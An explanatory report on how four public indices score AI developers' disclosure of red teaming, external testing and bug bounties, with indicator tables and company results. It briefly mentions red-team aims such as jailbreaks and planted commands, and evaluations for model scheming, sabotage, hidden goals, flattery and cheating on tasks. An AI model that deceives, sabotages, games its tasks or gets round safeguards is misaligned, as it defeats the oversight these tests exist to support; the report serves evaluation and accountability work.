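# How public indices and ratings score AI developers' disclosure of red teaming

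## What is red-team disclosure, and who scores it?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. A tester may try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or hide a command in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows it. The name comes from military exercises in which one group, the red team, played the enemy. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind red-team their models before release and publish some account of the tests, which is their red-team disclosure. Outsiders rely heavily on this disclosure because they can rarely watch the tests or repeat them under the same conditions.

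Since 2023, four public projects have scored AI developers on what they disclose or promise about red teaming and related tests: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. Their raters read different documents and ask different questions about them, although the scores look superficially similar.

### The terms

Red teaming is one kind of risk evaluation, which is any test of a model for harmful capabilities or behaviour. An automated test that asks the model a fixed list of virology questions and marks its answers is a risk evaluation, but it is not red teaming because nobody is trying to break the model's safeguards. A human uplift trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes as a controlled experiment on how far AI increases people's ability to cause real-world harm, is also a risk evaluation but not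 red teaming.

Much red teaming tests for risks that have already been identified, such as bioweapons or hacking, so even thorough testing can miss other dangers. Open-ended red teaming looks for risks that nobody has listed yet. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, recommends that developers use it to uncover new threats, alongside reviewing the existing literature.

External testing is risk evaluation by people outside the developer, before or after release. The Future of Life Institute counts three kinds: tests of a model by outside experts before release, checks by outside experts on the developer's own evaluations, and bug bounties, which reward people for finding and reporting safety flaws. Outside testers vary in how independent they are of the developer. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside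 evaluator, and about the evaluator's commercial dependence on them.

Much of the evidence is in two kinds of document, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a model and reports its properties and tests. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models, mostly ones that do not exist yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines frameworks as corporate policies that outline risk management practices and justify how those practices keep risk acceptable. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) defines them as policies on how companies "intend" to keep risks in check. *Common Elements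 of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists among their usual contents a timetable for when and how often the company must run its evaluations.

### A detailed disclosure and a bare one

The following two examples are invented. In the system card for a new model, a developer writes that eleven specialists from two named outside organisations tested a near-final version for six weeks, first with its safety filters on and then with them off. They found nine ways to obtain dangerous instructions, and the developer closed seven of them before release. Another developer's system card says only that red teaming was done before release.

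The detailed card gives the testers, the time, the access and the results, so a reader can question each item. Six weeks may be too short, and the near-final version the testers used may differ from the one on sale. The developer also ought to explain why two known weaknesses stayed open. The bare sentence gives a reader no details to question, because it would be true whether forty experts had worked for three months or two employees had spent an afternoon on it.

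### Practice, disclosure, commitment and judged quality

A score for red teaming can measure what a developer did (practice), what it published about that work (disclosure), what it promises to do (commitment), or how good an outsider thinks any of this is (judged quality). A developer can easily score well on one of these and poorly on another.

Most readers care about developers' actual testing practice, which is also the hardest thing to assess. The Risk Assessment domain, one of six in the Future of Life Institute's index, aims to judge the tests companies have carried out rather than their stated commitments. But its evidence comes from company publications, companies' answers to the institute's survey, and the findings of journalists and outside researchers. The institute concedes that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It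 also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. A scorer working from documents would not know if a developer that published only a sentence about its red teaming had tested its model better than one that published a detailed account, though it may have.

Disclosure is much easier to check, since the information is either on the page or missing from it. One indicator asks, "Are the parties contracted to evaluate model risks disclosed?" The detailed card would satisfy it and the bare one would not. A developer earns the point for naming the specialists, regardless of how good they were. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine, explains that the Transparency Index as a whole also scores what a company discloses, and that a good model can come with little transparency or the reverse.

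A company may do less than it commits to, or more. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. They also note that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research publication. If its current framework does not mention the practice, it is unclear whether a scorer should give credit for it, because it might be a standing habit of the company or an experiment that ended years ago. This uncertainty was one of their reasons for scoring only the frameworks. Wording matters a good deal in such a score, and a company that says it "may consider" a measure gets less than one that says it "will" take it.

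Ratings of quality depend partly on who does the rating. Two outsiders can disagree about whether the tests are weak, the report thin or the promise vague. Some scorers try to avoid such subjectivity. Stelling and colleagues, for example, assess whether a framework describes a process, and they acknowledge that a company could score well by promising third-party audits and then hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. Their scoring still requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially", for 25%, or "moderately", for 50%.

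### The four projects

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the oldest of the four. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that are trained on vast amounts of data and underlie other products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), describes an academic project that has scored major developers on 100 indicators since 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released its AI Safety Index in 2024. The institute's staff gather the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades.

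SaferAI is based in France, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on the July 2025 ratings. AI Lab Watch is a one-man website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who lists actions AI companies could take for safety and gathers public information on what they are doing. He rebuilt his scorecard from scratch in May 2025. In the announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he was somewhat uneasy about the numbers and saw the site mostly as "a collection of information". One reader asked him what a score of 37% was supposed to mean.

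| | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT | Future of Life Institute, with a panel of seven reviewers | SaferAI, a nonprofit | Zach Stein-Perlman |
| First edition | October 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Latest edition | December 2025 (third) | July 2026 (fourth, "Summer 2026") | Update of July 2026 | Rebuilt in May 2025, last update 15 September 2025 |
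| Companies covered | 13 | 9 | 12 (December 2025) | 7 |
| What the scorers read | Reports that companies write for the index, or that the index team compiles from public information | Public documents, survey answers, news reports, results on outside benchmarks | Safety frameworks only; in 2024, all public documents | Public information |
| Form of the score | 0 or 1 on each of 100 indicators | Letter grade in each of six domains, averaged into an overall grade | Weighted percentage over 65 criteria (December 2025) | Weighted percentage |
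| Mainly measures | Disclosure | Judged quality | Commitment | Practice, as far as public information shows it |

The last row is simplified. The institute's reviewers also grade safety frameworks, which are commitments, and the answers to its survey are a form of disclosure. Stein-Perlman's percentages involve a lot of his own judgement.

Only five companies appear in all four projects: Anthropic, Google (or its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Which other companies a project covers depends on how it selects them. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its 2026 edition mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Stelling and colleagues included only companies that had published a framework after promising one at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting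 in 2024. Mistral, the French developer, made that promise but had not published a framework, so it has no SaferAI score, though the other two organised indices cover it.

The ratings also differ in what they examine. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) pairs each company with one flagship model, for instance OpenAI with o3 and Anthropic with Claude 4. SaferAI scores a company's policy, regardless of which model is current. A policy can also change after it is scored. The SaferAI paper covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

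Companies supply some of the evidence used to score them. For the 2025 Transparency Index, seven of the thirteen companies wrote their own reports. The index team compiled the other six, using an AI agent to look for material the team had missed. The Future of Life Institute sent out a survey of 35 questions, six of them about external testing before release, and five of its nine companies answered. Its reviewers assessed the other four without survey answers.

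The projects also have ties to one another and to the companies. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence to grade safety frameworks, though the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. It also takes some of its evidence on companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch. If two of these projects agree about a company, they may therefore have started from the same material. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework and later scored it, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the scores were final before then and that he had no part in the project afterwards.

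The Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition on 2 December 2026. Exame treated the 2025 Transparency Index as the current one in mid-October 2026. A later edition of the Transparency Index may have come out since, because it has no fixed release month. Its three editions came out in October, May and December. The Future of Life Institute's survey of related work is the source for the July 2026 update of SaferAI's ratings and the September 2025 date for AI Lab Watch.

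None of the four projects publishes a separate score for red teaming. Anyone who wants one has to pick out the relevant items, which are a small part of each project. In the Transparency Index, each indicator is worth one point out of a hundred, and other indicators cover training data, computing power and the use of models after release. Most of the AI Safety Index's testing indicators are in the Risk Assessment domain, one of six that count equally. A company that rose from F (0) to A+ (4.3) in that domain and changed nothing else would gain about 0.7 of a grade point overall. Reviewers set their own weights within the domain, so nobody can work out how much of a grade is due to external testing.

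SaferAI's criterion for open-ended red teaming falls under risk identification, one of four equally weighted dimensions. The other three include matters such as information security and whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. AI Lab Watch puts its items on testing under risk assessment, one of several categories. A company's overall grade can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how it tests its models, such as a new whistleblowing policy or a military contract.

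## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score red teaming, and which developers get the points?

A company gets one point in the Transparency Index for each of the 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies, so publishing its terms of use earns as much as naming the people it hired to test for risks. Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence question, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a passing answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its use after release.

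### From documents to a score

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers in late April and asked each to write a report answering all 100 questions for its flagship model. Companies had four weeks, with up to two more on request. Seven companies wrote reports, and the team added six others because of their importance in the industry. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and were not added, so the edition does not cover how they disclose red teaming.

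The team searched company websites, model cards, research papers, code repositories and regulatory filings to compile a report on each of the six. Its AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, ran the same search separately. For the average company, the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the humans found material that the agent had missed on 8. Most of the agent's additional finds concerned the period after release, including bug bounties and rules for outside researchers, where the evidence is scattered across many web pages. The team checked the agent's results, some of which were irrelevant, and added the useful ones to the reports. A score of 0 can still mean that nobody found the right page, though two searches and a reply from the company make that less likely.

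Two members of the team then independently scored each report, giving every indicator a 1 or a 0. Across the thirteen companies, this came to 1,300 decisions. When they disagreed, they discussed the case until they reached agreement and recorded a reason for the score.

Every company next received its draft scores and the reasons for them, whether or not it had written its own report, and had a week to send a first reply. Many replied at length, by email and in meetings, and total scores generally rose. Parts of these exchanges remain in the published score sheets. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the entry on whether safeguards work still includes Anthropic's request that the scorers list any risks they think it has neglected, so that it can respond. Anthropic received the point for that indicator. The sheets give the disclosure, the score and the scorers' reason for each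 indicator, so readers can check individual decisions instead of relying on the total.

The earlier editions used much the same procedure but different evidence. In 2023 the team gathered public information on ten companies itself. In 2024 it scored only the fourteen companies that submitted reports, in which they could disclose information they had never made public before.

### The risk indicators of 2023 and 2024

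The index's first two editions used the same 100 indicators. On risk, scorers looked for a list of the model's risks that a layperson could understand. They also checked whether outside parties had evaluated the risks, and whether the developer had tested the model before release for unintended harms, such as bias, and malicious uses, such as disinformation. Separate subdomains covered the model's limitations and its trustworthiness.

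In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues left only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. Another 36 are rewritten, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. They combined limitations and trustworthiness into a single Risks subdomain of five indicators, two of which cover who evaluates the risks. Earlier editions left the standard for reproducibility unclear, but developers must now release open-source code and prompts to meet it. A new subdomain on monitoring after release added bug bounties, policies for reporting flaws and legal protection for researchers.

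The merger removed a distinction that matters for red teaming, between testing for malicious use and testing for accidental harm. Under the 2025 rules, a single point covers both, and a developer earns it with results for a majority of the risks on its own list. A developer that listed bias, invented facts, privacy leaks, bioweapons and hacking could earn the point with results for only the first three, even if no tester had tried to misuse the model.

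### The 2025 indicators that bear on red teaming

Nine of the 100 indicators relate to red teaming. Five make up the Risks subdomain, one is in Model Mitigations, and three are in Post-deployment Monitoring.

| Indicator | Subdomain | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Risks taxonomy | Risks | A complete list of the risks the developer considered |
| Risks evaluation | Risks | Numerical results for most of the listed risks, from tests before release, published at release |
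| External reproducibility of risks evaluation | Risks | Open-source code and prompts with which outsiders can reproduce all the risk results |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Risks | The names of independent evaluators, the terms of their work and any payments, or a statement that there were no such evaluators |
| External risk evaluation | Risks | Figures on all the parties contracted to evaluate risks, or a statement that there were none |
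| Mitigations efficacy | Model Mitigations | Risk results before and after the developer added its safeguards in the last phase of training, or a statement that it added none |
| AI bug bounty | Post-deployment Monitoring | A public reward programme for reporting flaws that covers the model |
| Responsible disclosure policy | Post-deployment Monitoring | A clear process by which outsiders can report the model's flaws |
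| Safe harbor | Post-deployment Monitoring | The developer's policy on legal action against outsiders who test the model in good faith |

The words "red teaming" do not appear in the nine questions or in the notes for the six indicators on risks and mitigations. The scorers use red teaming only as evidence. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 mentions expert red teaming by the consultancy Deloitte, and the scorers counted Deloitte among the parties contracted to evaluate risks.

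The name "external risk evaluation" is confusing because the notes extend the indicator to contractors who are not independent of the developer and to work done after release. Independence matters only for "pre-deployment risk evaluation". Of the nine indicators, that one comes closest to external testing in the usual sense, and its conditions are among the hardest to meet.

The conditions for "risks evaluation" suit benchmarks better than red teaming. The team's example answer lists five risks and gives the rate at which attacks succeeded for each on HarmBench, a public suite for attacking models automatically. Human red teamers often produce less tidy results, such as a description of three attacks that worked and a guess at why. Open-ended red teaming fits the conditions even less well, because its most valuable result is a risk nobody had listed. A developer can publish such findings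 in full and still not earn the point, which requires precise numbers for risks the developer has already named.

The invented system card described earlier, in which eleven specialists from two named organisations found nine ways to obtain dangerous instructions, would probably earn the point for external risk evaluation because it identifies the testers and gives their number. It would not earn the point for pre-deployment evaluation because it doesn't disclose the terms of the work or any payment. It also gives no rates of harmful behaviour for a list of risks, and no code or prompts, so it would not earn those points either. If the card added a complete list of risks, it would still score only two out of five, or 40%.

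Now suppose that another developer lists five risks, runs a public benchmark for each, and releases the results and the code on launch day. It also states that no outsiders evaluated the model and that it hired no contractors to do so. This developer satisfies all five indicators under the published conditions and scores 100%, even though nobody tried to break the model by hand. That is defensible for an index of transparency, because readers of the developer's documents know exactly what was and was not done, but it makes the Risks percentage a poor guide to red teaming.

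The three indicators on monitoring after release cover outsiders who look for weaknesses on their own initiative. A bug bounty pays them, a disclosure policy gives them somewhere to send what they find, and a safe harbor protects them from being sued for looking. The bug bounty indicator requires the developer to run a public programme. The safe harbor indicator requires only disclosure, so a developer could technically satisfy it by announcing that it will sue researchers.

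Some other indicators cover the access that outsiders need to test a model. Five companies (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclose how outside researchers can get free credits to use their models, and only Amazon and IBM adequately disclose whether they grant anyone special access. The table leaves out these indicators because they cover access for any purpose, not just red teaming.

### Which developers got the points

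The thirteen companies averaged 32% on the Risks subdomain. The table below shows each company's result on the five risk indicators, with 1 for a pass, and its percentage score in each of the three subdomains. Wan and colleagues give the percentages and name the companies that passed on risks evaluation, reproducibility and external evaluation, but for the risks taxonomy they give only the number of passes, nine. The entries for the taxonomy and pre-deployment evaluation are calculated from these figures.

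| Company | Risks taxonomy | Risks evaluation | Reproducibility | Pre-deployment evaluation | External evaluation | Risks | Model Mitigations | Post-deployment Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 71% |
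| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| Writer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 86% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20% | 43% |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
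| **Passes or average** | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 32% | 37% | 43% |

Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published adequate test results for those risks when they released the model. Google and Meta got only the point for listing risks. A developer that publishes thorough results a month after launch gets no point for them, because the public had the model without them until then.

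Twelve of the thirteen companies, by contrast, passed the equivalent indicator for capabilities, which covers tests of what the model does well. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to incentives, since good capability results help sell a product while published risk results might help someone sue. That is plausible, but the rules also differ. According to the notes in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a developer can get the capabilities point with an incomplete evaluation of several capabilities, but needs results for most of the risks it lists to get the risks point. OpenAI got the capabilities point without defining a precise list of capabilities. The stricter test for risks may therefore explain part of the gap between twelve and four.

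Only IBM published risk evaluations that outsiders can reproduce. Anthropic uses some public tests but keeps others private because the questions could be dangerous and later models may be trained on the answers if a test is published. OpenAI pointed to its open-source evaluation tools, but the scorers found that these omitted some of its risk tests, such as its simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic's reasons are good ones for tests about biological weapons. They also apply to red teaming, since attackers could use a full set of successful attack prompts, so missing this point does not necessarily reflect badly on a developer.

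Eight companies listed the safeguards they added in the last phase of training, and five of them explained which safeguard addresses which risk. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on whether the safeguards work, and none of them made that evidence reproducible. This evidence matters for red teaming because the usual purpose of attacking a safeguarded model is to learn whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI compared the released model with a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reported, among other results, that Claude Opus 4 answered 98.76% of a set of forbidden requests harmlessly with its new safeguards on.

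The percentages for Post-deployment Monitoring cover seven indicators. Three are relevant here (bug bounty, disclosure policy and safe harbor), and four concern other matters such as incident reports and user feedback. For some companies, the percentages are enough to work out the three relevant results. IBM passed all seven indicators, so it passed these three, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI passed none. OpenAI passed five and Anthropic four. Wan and colleagues note that the bug bounty is one of only two indicators in the whole index that OpenAI satisfies and Anthropic does not, so the two companies must have the same result on the other six, including disclosure policy and safe harbor.

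The index's team does not publish a score for red teaming, but adding up the nine indicators gives a rough tally. IBM would have nine points out of nine, DeepSeek one, and Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI none. OpenAI would have one more point than Anthropic. The overall index orders several companies differently, so it can't be read as a ranking of red-team disclosure. It puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI behind Amazon and Google, which both do worse than OpenAI on risks.

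### The point that Anthropic and OpenAI missed

Wan and colleagues do not state how many companies passed "pre-deployment risk evaluation", but their other figures give the answer. Each indicator is worth 20% of the subdomain, so the Risks percentages add up to 21 passes. The other four indicators account for 9 + 4 + 1 + 5 = 19 of them. That leaves two. (The same sum for Model Mitigations comes out exactly, with 24 passes both ways, so the percentages and the text appear to be consistent.)

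The two companies that passed on pre-deployment evaluation must be IBM and Writer. IBM passed all five indicators. Writer passed two, and one of them must be the risks taxonomy, because nine companies scored above zero and nine have a taxonomy. Wan and colleagues do not name Writer among the companies that passed on evaluation, reproducibility or external evaluation, so its second point can only be for pre-deployment evaluation.

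Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 0, even though they are the companies with long lists of outside testers. Anthropic's sheet lists Apollo Research, which tested an early version of the model for sabotage, along with Deloitte, the American and British government AI institutes, and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's sheet lists the same two institutes, Apollo Research, METR and the security organisation Pattern Labs. According to that sheet, outside assessors received early versions of the model as well as the final candidates.

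According to the notes, a developer has to disclose the terms of the analysis and any payment between the parties, as well as a list of names. In the example answer, METR decides whether to publish its results but has to show them to the developer first, and it receives no money. Stanford CRFM says it gave Anthropic a 0 because the terms of engagement were missing. For OpenAI, it cites missing terms and a lack of information about payments.

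A good argument for this strictness is that readers should give less weight to a favourable result if the developer pays its testers and can stop them from publishing, and they can't make that adjustment without knowing the terms. Wan and colleagues point to unresolved questions about how independent contracted evaluators are. A developer under a non-disclosure agreement can still pass if it names every outside evaluator and discloses whatever terms it is free to disclose.

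A developer can also earn the point by stating that no outsider evaluated the model before release. A company that allowed no outside evaluation and disclosed this would therefore score higher on this indicator than Anthropic or OpenAI did. The points for IBM and Writer could reflect a full account of outside testing, an account limited by confidentiality, or a statement that no outside testing took place. The score is the same in all three cases, so readers can't use it to tell how hard outsiders tried to break the model.

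### What a 0 or a 1 leaves out

The subdomain has only five indicators, so the decision on any one of them moves a company's score by 20 percentage points. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have scored 80% if the scorers had accepted a list of named testers without the terms. If the scorers had been as strict about external risk evaluation as they were about the terms, which was a real possibility, both companies would have scored 40%.

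The notes for external risk evaluation require the number of companies, non-profits, government bodies, independent contractors and researchers contracted. The passages in Anthropic's sheet name organisations but give no such counts. The scorers gave OpenAI the point for two contracted parties, the American and British institutes, although the preceding entry on the same sheet names three more outside assessors. OpenAI says it "granted early access" to the institutes, which is not obviously a contract. The scorers applied a demanding rule literally for one indicator and a similar rule generously for the next, and the 60% depends on both choices.

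A developer that barely meets a requirement also gets the same point as one that far exceeds it. For the risks taxonomy, Anthropic's evidence covers risks ranging from weapons and child safety to hidden goals, flattery of users and models that cheat on their tasks. OpenAI's entry relies on the three categories of its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each company got one point. OpenAI's system card also covers other risks, including jailbreaks and bias, but OpenAI would have received the point without them.

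A short list of risks can even make the next point easier to earn. To score on "risks evaluation", a developer must publish results for a majority of the risks it has named, so a developer that names three needs results for two, and one that names twenty needs results for eleven. If a red team finds new risks and adds them to the list, the developer must publish more results to earn the point.

Developers with the same score of 0 can differ in what they disclose, just as those with a 1 can. Anthropic scored 0 for reproducibility although some of its tests are public and it gave reasons for withholding others. xAI also scored 0 on that indicator, but it earned no points for risk disclosure of any kind. Someone comparing the two companies on red teaming would learn more from a brief look at the score sheets, which contain the evidence and the scorers' reasons, than from the difference between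 60% and 0%.

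## How does the FLI AI Safety Index grade developers' risk testing?

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can mark a company down for poor tests even if it has described them in full, which scorers for the Transparency Index can't do. But readers see little of how an FLI reviewer got from the evidence to a letter grade, so the grades are harder to check than the Transparency Index's scores of 0 or 1.

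### From evidence to a letter grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff emailed their survey to the companies on 20 April and gathered evidence until 3 June. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, which have a column for each company under every indicator. In the sheets, they also summarised relevant laws, including new ones in California, New York and Illinois, and explained how regulation affects what Chinese companies publish. The staff found no binding national rules in China on how companies should assess severe risks from advanced models.

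The seven reviewers received the sheets and the survey answers on 3 June. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could add short justifications. The institute quotes some of these anonymously but keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers all found the company mediocre or disagreed sharply.

The sheet for Risk Assessment gives reviewers a scale to work from. They can add a plus or a minus to each letter.

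| Grade | Number | Standard for Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | Comprehensive evaluations that are valid, reproducible and independently reviewed; no potential for serious harm |
| B | 3.0 | Robust evaluations with limited external review; serious harms well controlled |
| C | 2.0 | Partial evaluations of uneven quality with little external input; serious harms mostly controlled |
| D | 1.0 | Fragmented, weak evaluations with no external review; serious harms poorly controlled |
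| F | 0 | No credible evaluation; serious harm uncontrolled |

The scale combines how well a company tests with how well it controls harm, so there is no obvious grade for a company with excellent tests and a dangerous product. It also doesn't define "external review". If the phrase means an outside check of the company's own evaluations, the sheets show no such check for any of the nine companies, and all of them would fit the description of a D on that point.

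A plus adds 0.3 to a letter grade's numeric value, and a minus subtracts 0.3. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C for Risk Assessment, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3, or about 2.43.

The institute appears to round down when it converts an average back into a letter. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 became a C+ (2.3), although it was 0.04 short of a B- (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 became an F. The domain letters seem to follow the same rule. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, has a published overall score of 0.88, but its score could be at most 0.82 if the institute rounded domain averages to the nearest letter. A C+ in Risk Assessment can therefore mean any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F any score below 0.7.

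### The three indicators on internal testing

The domain has six indicators, three on tests that companies run themselves and three on work by outsiders. The evidence for each company covers one flagship model. For Anthropic this was Claude Opus 4.7, which is less capable than the company's Mythos Preview model.

The **dangerous capability evaluations** indicator covers whether a company tests a model before release for abilities that could cause severe harm. The staff present the evidence in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment (a model deceiving people or pursuing goals they did not give it), and manipulation. For each area, they summarise what the company concluded and why, which tests it ran, and how it ran them.

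Much of the red teaming in the sheets appears here. Nine experts in biology and two in chemistry red-teamed Opus 4.7 to see how well it could help with known weapons. They found the model good at combining published research, but weak at devising new approaches and overconfident about whether steps would succeed. Google DeepMind's experts designed red-teaming scenarios for each stage of an attack and compared the results with what someone could do using the web alone. The entries for xAI's Grok 4.1 contain much less, mostly question sets and public benchmarks, and xAI's model card assigns no risk level.

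The index lists no evidence for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral in any of the five areas. Z.ai reported that its model scored 43.2% on a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the staff noted that this had nothing to do with risk assessment. Companies can report the same test either to warn of a model's risks or to promote the model.

**Elicitation.** A model can seem safer than it is if the company doesn't try hard to bring out everything it can do, so this indicator measures how clearly the company explains those efforts. They can include giving the model tools, more computing time or repeated attempts, or testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, and Meta reported results for up to thirty attempts on one set. xAI disclosed only that it had tested versions without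 safeguards, and the four companies with no capability evidence disclosed nothing. Most of Google DeepMind's entry comes from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, because the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to it.

None of the nine companies ran a controlled human uplift trial on the model the reviewers graded. Anthropic had run two on the previous version, Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with doctorates tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. An outside laboratory, Panoplia, had tested whether several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work more than internet access did. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since the system card for GPT-5. Because the index grades one model at a time, Anthropic gets no direct credit for its trials on Opus 4.6, which was released and replaced between editions.

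### The three indicators on outsiders

**Independent review of safety evaluations.** An outsider who checks a company's own tests should ideally see the logs, repeat some of the tests, judge whether the company reported them accurately and drew fair conclusions, and publish the findings uncensored. The index's entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company met its safety framework obligations, a narrower question than whether its tests were good.

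On external safety testing before deployment, the sheets cover who the testers were, what they tested, how much access they had and when they finished. Reviewers also look at the testers' independence, based on whom they work for and whether they choose their own methods, control their own access and can publish.

The last indicator, on bug bounties, focuses on flaws in how a model behaves rather than ordinary software bugs. One such flaw is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many forbidden questions.

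Only five companies have anything to show for either of these last two indicators.

| Company and model | Outside testers before release | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Private programme; up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the American and British government institutes, outside red teamers | Biological risks only, April to June 2026; $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
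| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Open programme for flaws and abuse in AI products; up to $20,000 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Open programme for privacy and security flaws; up to $30,000 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | Ordinary security flaws; up to $20,000 |

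Meta lists the most outside organisations, but four of its eight worked on biosecurity in a broader sense, which included planning tests and interpreting results. Anthropic lists only one, the British institute, though it had named five outside evaluators of Claude 4 in the 2025 Transparency Index. The institute had deep access and could see Opus 4.7's full reasoning when it studied the model for signs of misalignment.

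The bounty programmes are hard to compare by their maximum rewards because they cover different things. xAI's excludes model behaviour altogether, so it doesn't cover what the indicator is meant to assess. Meta's partly does, where researchers extract training data from a model. The institute's summary of Meta's progress praises bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but its grading sheet describes the programme as restricted to privacy and security. The sheet is more likely to be right because it includes the specific rules. Nobody outside the panel knows whether the discrepancy affected Meta's grade.

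Two other domains also cover red teaming. Under Safety Frameworks, reviewers consider whether a company promises to use it to identify risks. Under Current Harms, they see results from public benchmarks that attack the models. In one benchmark of attacks on AI agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 resisted better than the other models with results. These benchmarks measure the finished model, regardless of what its developer tested or disclosed. Alibaba Cloud, for example, had the highest average of any company on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, 0.98 out of 1, but its Risk Assessment sheet contained no evidence of dangerous capability tests.

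### What companies told the survey

The survey's section on external testing is headed "6 Questions" but contains seven. They ask:

- whether the company commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model before release, and which ones;
- what financial, governance or commercial ties it had to each;
- how much technical access the testers had;
- how long the longest continuous period of access was;
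- whether testers could publish their findings;
- how far the company limited their use of the model;
- whether it logged and kept what they typed and what the model answered.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered all seven questions about external testing. Meta answered three, on who tested the model, the access testers had and the limits on use. Anthropic answered two, on who tested the model and what the testers could publish. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such testing, so it had no further questions in the section. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey. The count of five respondents overstates how much the institute learned about external testing, since only two answered every question.

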